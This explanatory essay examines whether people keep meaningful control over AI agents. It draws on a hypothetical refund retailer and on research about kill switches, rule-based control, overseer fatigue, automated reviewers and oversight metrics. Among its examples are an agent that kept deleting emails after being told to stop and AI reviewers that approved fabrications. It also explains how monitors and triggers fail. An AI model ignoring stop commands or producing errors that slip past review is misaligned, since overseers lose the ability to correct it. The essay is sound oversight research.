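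But the threat of liability hasn't yet led many organisations to build a working off switch. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and ITPro reports that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted. Some of these organisations may have had an untested switch, and some may have run few agents, so the survey doesn't show that all of them were unable to stop an agent.

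In securities regulation, a signed certificate may not satisfy the law. The US market-access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply with the rule. Knight Capital signed such a certificate a few months before its trading failure, but the Securities and Exchange Commission found it defective because it stated only that the firm had processes in place to comply.

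A duty to name someone is therefore most useful when it falls on the person who decides how many agents run, how many people watch them and how much the company spends on stopping them. At the retailer, that person is an executive, not the staff member on shift. To check whether the duty has any practical effect, a regulator could ask the executive for the date and stop time of the last drill, and ask the staff member whether she could have pressed the button without calling anyone.

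## Do these tools leave people meaningfully in control?

These tools can leave people meaningfully in control of work like refunds, because a company can write down most of what matters and have software enforce it. In open-ended work, the tools let people limit damage and stop the agents, but people often know too little about what the agents are doing to judge it. Researchers disagree about whether that counts as control. Some argue that people control agents by writing rules for machines to enforce. Others reply that supervising agents weakens the skill it requires, that monitoring isn't enough, or that companies should hold agents back until people can keep up. An operator can test some of these claims by planting mistakes and counting how many its staff catch, but such tests can't rule out a rare disaster.

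### What control would have to mean

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed such a theory, based on a philosophical account of when people are responsible for their actions.

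"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" sets two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used it and properly understands it.

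Neither condition requires a person to be present for each action. A payment tool that blocks a payment to an unfamiliar card at 3 a.m. responds to the support manager's reasons while she is asleep. Someone whose job is to push a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, on this theory, control depends mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons and changes when those reasons change, and less on how directly they operate it.

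Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the person instead of the system. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that an overseer needs four things:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to see a risk and know what would reduce it
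- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk

A stop button that doesn't work is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The Meta director had only a pseudo-option when she messaged her agent to stop deleting her emails, because the message didn't stop it. An overseer's self-control can fail even when every button works, because the job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

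Lack of power may also affect how much people think they know. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results describe how people felt, so they don't show that overseers without a choice would have performed worse.

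### What fieldwork in a fly laboratory found

Passi and Singh, who work with the research institute Data & Society, studied a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do the lab's ordinary work. They concluded that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. The first three make the fourth possible, since operators can't make good use of a pause button if they can't tell when to press it.

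One of the laboratory's tasks shows how much oversight depends on knowing the subject. An agent had to label each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, began by plotting the positions of the left and right leg tips. A walking fly moves those legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. Ryo can check this in a few seconds, but someone who knew nothing about flies wouldn't know what pattern to look for.

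Even he could miss a mistake in how the agent lines up the data. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent has to match the leg data to a second file that records when the fly walks. Python counts from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible.

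Passi and Singh found that the agent systems they observed mostly offered intervention and sometimes control, but did much less to support knowledge and observation. Adding an approval prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done. They studied a few cases closely, so their evidence shows how oversight fails but not how often.

### The conditions at the refund company

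The three accounts overlap. Passi and Singh's knowledge and observation together give an overseer epistemic access, while their control and intervention are forms of causal power. The retailer's tools meet some of the conditions much better than others:

| Condition | What helps to meet it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Payment limits, and approval rules that cover every kind of payout | Agents follow the mistaken note instead of the real policy |
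| Tracing | Delegation records that lead to the support manager | She doesn't know that agents can edit the policy file |
| Causal power | The kill switch, and budgets that slow losses while staff decide | The bank has already completed the refunds |
| Epistemic access | Evidence bundles and searchable logs | Three people can look at only 3% of cases |
| Self-control | A queue budget that keeps the workload manageable | Staff approve requests by habit |
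| Fitting intentions | A promise not to punish stops made in good faith | Managers reward the shift that clears the most cases |

The kill switch contributes to only one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, causal power. When the mistaken note tripled refunds, staff had a working switch from the start but took six minutes to notice the problem. After that, they met the conditions fairly well. The tracking condition, however, had failed as soon as the agents began following the note, because the agents were no longer responding to the manager's reasons for paying refunds.

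Tracing is less clear. The records lead to the support manager, who authorised the orchestrator. If she knew that any agent could change the policy file and accepted the risk, the chain ends with someone who understood the system. If nobody told her, the records identify someone to blame but don't show that anyone was in control.

### The case for control by rules

Nobody can step in during a transaction that takes a few milliseconds. Blycha and colleagues argue that a person can exercise judgement over such an action only beforehand. They call this "judgment written in advance" and compare it to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. A trade within those settings is fairly treated as the investor's own decision, even if the investor is asleep when it happens. Companies have long controlled large workforces in a similar way, by giving each employee limited authority.

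In their design, software checks each action against the written rules before the action runs. People see only the cases that the rules can't settle or that the rules reserve for human judgement, so one person can govern far more actions than anyone could read. The retailer's $500 refund limit already works this way, and it applies as strictly at the end of the night as at the start.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that rules don't cover what their author forgot to include. For example, an agent could obey a price ceiling and trade only with approved partners, yet still price in a way that misleads customers. They propose adding a model that judges actions against a standard written in ordinary language and sends doubtful ones to a person. They haven't yet tested the whole design and list empirical validation among their open questions.

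They also expect to train software on the responsible person's past decisions. That software could tighten an agent's limits on its own but would need the person's approval to loosen them. This is a sensible safeguard if the person made those past decisions carefully. But Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and software trained on a record like that might propose to stop asking permission for almost everything.

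### The case that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues object that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who watches an agent work gets less practice at the task, knows less about the current situation, and so becomes worse at spotting the agent's mistakes. Better agents can add to the problem by giving the person fewer reasons to pay attention. Someone who starts a job with agents already in place may never learn the task.

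They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate models, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- People might adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise and keep track of.
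- Better displays might solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention and skill that long use of agents can weaken.
- Models might become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody needs to watch them. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that the ratings used in training come partly from people whose judgement has already slipped.

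Their argument about attention is strong and agrees with decades of research on automation. Some of their evidence for lasting loss of skill is only loosely related. For example, they cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't measure whether a refund supervisor can still recognise a bad refund. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't show it happening.

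### The case that monitoring can't carry the load

Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who argues that monitoring very capable agents at superhuman speed will be expensive and that human oversight isn't an adequate solution on its own. Agents used as monitors are exposed to the same risks, and noticing a problem doesn't prevent it. Kolt also draws on three other legal scholars' point that it is odd to rely on people to check a system that a company bought because it outperforms people.

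Gardhouse and colleagues, who include Kolt, extend the argument to kill switches. A switch that trips on certain events works only if somebody has specified those events in advance, and agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist. They think the EU AI Act makes a similar mistake by assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing it is technically feasible.

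The objection to triggers is partly right. The retailer doesn't have to foresee a mistaken policy note to catch its effects, because a limit on refunds per minute would trip whatever the cause. But an agent that copied one customer's record to an outside address every hour wouldn't noticeably change any count. General triggers work best against large, sudden problems, and a person who notices another kind of problem can still press the switch.

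### The case for holding agents back

If agents work too fast for people to supervise, a company could give those people less to supervise. Manheim and Homewood argue that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and that a company should have to show that its methods are good enough for the risk. Stating that there is a human in the loop doesn't show this. Manheim and Homewood also cite a 2025 argument by Mitchell and other researchers that nobody should build fully autonomous general-purpose systems.

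The strongest reason to hold agents back is that reliable limits are hard to design for open-ended work. Manheim and Homewood think designing them will be impossible at least until researchers can build models of the world that support provable guarantees. Holding agents back would also give researchers time to learn which kinds of supervision work.

Having a person review every case can require far fewer agents or far more staff. Suppose the retailer wanted a person to spend one minute on each case and kept its staff busy no more than 70% of the time. Three people could then supervise 21 agents, which would close 126 cases an hour instead of 6,000. Keeping all 1,000 agents would take 143 people on every shift.

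A narrower restriction would give up much less. The retailer could let agents answer questions about parcels freely and hold back only the actions it can't undo. It could also add agents only while staff keep catching a set share of planted mistakes. But Mitchell and colleagues believe agents are improving faster than researchers are learning how to support the people who oversee them. If so, a company that promised to wait until people caught up might wait indefinitely.

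### Is writing the rules a form of control?

The weapons debate produced the same disagreement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two opposing views. In the first, commanders keep control by following NATO's procedures for planning attacks and choosing weapons. In the second, a person has to decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own tracking condition allows control through good planning, but only if the system keeps responding to the planners' reasons while it runs.

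That is harder to ensure with agents than with automated share trading. A trading program carries out a strategy that analysts wrote, whereas an agent, as Foster points out, works out its own steps. The retailer's rules limit what its agents can do, but an agent might follow them and still pay a $170 refund that nobody at the company would have chosen to give.

More detailed rules narrow that gap, but writing them takes work and reduces what the company gains by delegating. The fly laboratory debated how detailed its prompts should be. A minimal prompt gave the agent a goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps and helper functions. One researcher worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, leaving the agent only to assemble somebody else's method. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt,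 but that prompt cost more to run.

Rules therefore give strong control when their author would accept nearly every action they allow, and weaker control as that share falls. The retailer could measure the share by showing the support manager a random sample of permitted refunds and asking which she would have paid. If she would have refused a tenth of them, her rules are less precise than she thought.

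### Can automated reviewers handle unfamiliar cases?

The case for rules depends on AI reviewers to catch dangerous actions that the rules don't cover. In tests, these reviewers already miss a noticeable share of dangerous actions, and new kinds of mistake are probably harder for them to catch.

Wang and colleagues analysed failed multi-agent runs and found 44 in which a checking agent approved something it shouldn't have. The original mistakes were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six garbled handovers, four misread observations and two faulty instructions. Catching them would have required checking different things, such as where a claim came from, what state a system was really in, or whether the task was the one the user had asked for. A checker designed for one of these could easily miss the others. A checker also adds little if it has only the working agent's information.

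A vending machine experiment shows that oversight by a second agent can help in one place and fail in another. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, which lost money. Anthropic tried again with better models and oversight tools, including an agent that acted as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. That was in 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the case is weak evidence of how often such failures would happen now.

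People and agents may miss different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded how mixed teams corrected errors in three experiments. The human caught someone else's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, and the agent leading the team did so in 18%, 25% and 22%. Agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. The percentages cover only corrected errors, so they don't show how many errors everyone missed.

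People add most when they know something the software doesn't, such as how a fly walks or why a business pays refunds. That is a better reason to keep them involved than the idea that they are generally more reliable. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the 1,053 testers approved a plainly dangerous command that the company's automated reviewer would usually have blocked.

### Will commercial pressure leave the limits in place?

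All four positions assume, perhaps optimistically, that companies will keep whatever protection they choose. Passi and Singh observe that the market often favors agents that finish work smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike designs that stop them relying too heavily on AI. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work without supervision.

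The law may not counter this pressure. Gardhouse and colleagues read the EU AI Act as requiring developers of high-risk systems to design oversight measures and tell their customers about them. On their reading, the customers must assign competent overseers but have no clear duty beyond that to put complex measures into practice.

Companies have also tightened limits. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI now aims for automatic shutdown when problems are severe. But both acted after agents had caused trouble outside the companies' own systems, and it is too early to know whether the limits will last.

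Whether a company keeps a limit probably depends a great deal on who bears the loss without it. The retailer has good reason to keep its $500 limit, because it pays for every wrong refund. It has less reason to keep a slow check that protects customers' private data, since customers would bear most of the harm from a leak. Outside rules are most useful for limits that mainly protect people other than the company.

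### How to measure oversight

A company that claims its staff are in control can test the claim. Besides planting errors, Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking how people behave as they review agents' work. No single measure is enough, because each worrying sign also has an innocent explanation:

| Measure | Worrying sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | The share falls | The new errors are harder to spot |
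| Override rate, the share of agents' decisions that people reject | It falls | The agents have improved |
| Time per decision | It falls, or stays the same as cases get harder | Practice or clearer evidence has made people faster |
| Requests for more evidence | They don't rise with the stakes | The evidence bundle already contains enough |

The override rate is easier to interpret alongside the share of planted errors that staff catch. Suppose the retailer's staff used to overrule 8% of escalated refunds and now overrule 3%. If they still catch 85% of planted errors, the agents have probably improved, but if they now catch only half, the staff have probably stopped reading carefully.

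Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors staff catch. If they catch 34 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%. A change of a few points from one month to the next is therefore little evidence that staff have become better or worse at catching errors.

Comparing normal and unhurried decisions, as Reid and colleagues suggest, can also show why people miss things. The retailer might ask a panel with plenty of time and full records to judge 200 old decisions. Suppose the panel finds that staff should have refused 20 refunds but refused only nine of them. Other staff with similar experience then judge the same cases with the usual evidence but no deadline, and refuse 16 of the 20. Haste would account for about seven of the 11 misses, which a smaller workload could fix. The other four would call for better evidence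 or training.

For a rough overall figure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates:

share of errors corrected = coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of the work that reviewers check, detection is the share of the errors in that work that they find, and remediation is the share of those errors that they fix. If the retailer's staff check 3% of cases, find half the errors in them and fix 80% of what they find, they correct 1.2% of all errors. An automated reviewer that checks every case and finds 80% of the errors would raise the figure to 64% at the same remediation rate. But the formula gives a $5 mistake and a deleted database equal weight, so an operator should calculate it separately for the most serious errors.

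These measurements can also do harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting them is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge individual performance. People also adapt to targets. If the retailer sets a minimum of 30 seconds per decision, some staff will leave the request open for 30 seconds and then click "approve".

### Keeping some decisions for people

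Reid and colleagues recommend setting aside a share of decisions for people to make themselves. This helps people stay engaged and keep the skills they need to judge agents' decisions, and it produces examples for training AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to regularly do the task they oversee without AI, and suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted work.

At the retailer, each person might spend one hour of an eight-hour shift handling refunds from start to finish without suggestions from an agent, which is six cases a day at ten minutes each. That hour is an eighth of the time available for review, so the queue budget would have to shrink to match. The cases should be chosen at random, because staff who get only easy ones won't learn to recognise difficult ones.

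The retailer could also check whether the practice works by having one group of staff do the daily hour and another skip it, then comparing how well the two groups catch planted errors over several months. Neither paper reports such a trial for people who oversee agents, so nobody knows whether one hour a day is enough.

Handling six ordinary refunds a day also won't prepare staff for an orchestrator crash that leaves hundreds of sub-agents running. They need stand-down drills for that.

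### What the tests can't show about rare disasters

Planted errors test only for failures that somebody has thought of. Reid and colleagues describe their tests as showing which types of known failure the staff miss. A perfect score on wrong refunds and forged approvals is little evidence that staff would catch a kind of failure nobody has imagined.

Agents' real mistakes may also be harder to spot than planted ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI systems that do safety research, argues that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges. The errors that remain may therefore be the kind people miss, and pressure to review large amounts of work quickly makes them even easier to miss. If the same is true of refund agents, staff who catch 85% of planted errors will catch a smaller share of the agents' own.

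Some mistakes are discovered only when an outsider notices them. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, an outside academic spotted errors that a firm had made with an AI tool and published. In another case, the news app NewsBreak's AI published an invented account of a Christmas Day murder, and local police had to debunk it publicly. An operator should therefore count the mistakes that customers or other companies found first, since its own tests missed them.

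A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose disasters strike at random and the retailer has gone a full year without one. By the usual 95% standard, it can't rule out an average of three a year, because a rate of three would leave about one year in 20 free of disasters. It would need 30 clean years with the same agents, tools and staff to show by the same standard that disasters happen less than once a decade, but it will have replaced its models many times by then.

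To guard against the worst outcomes, operators have to rely more on limits they can check directly. The retailer can establish, without 30 years of data, that no agent's login can delete the customer database. Someone can attempt the deletion on a copy of the system, and try again whenever the software or the agents' permissions change.
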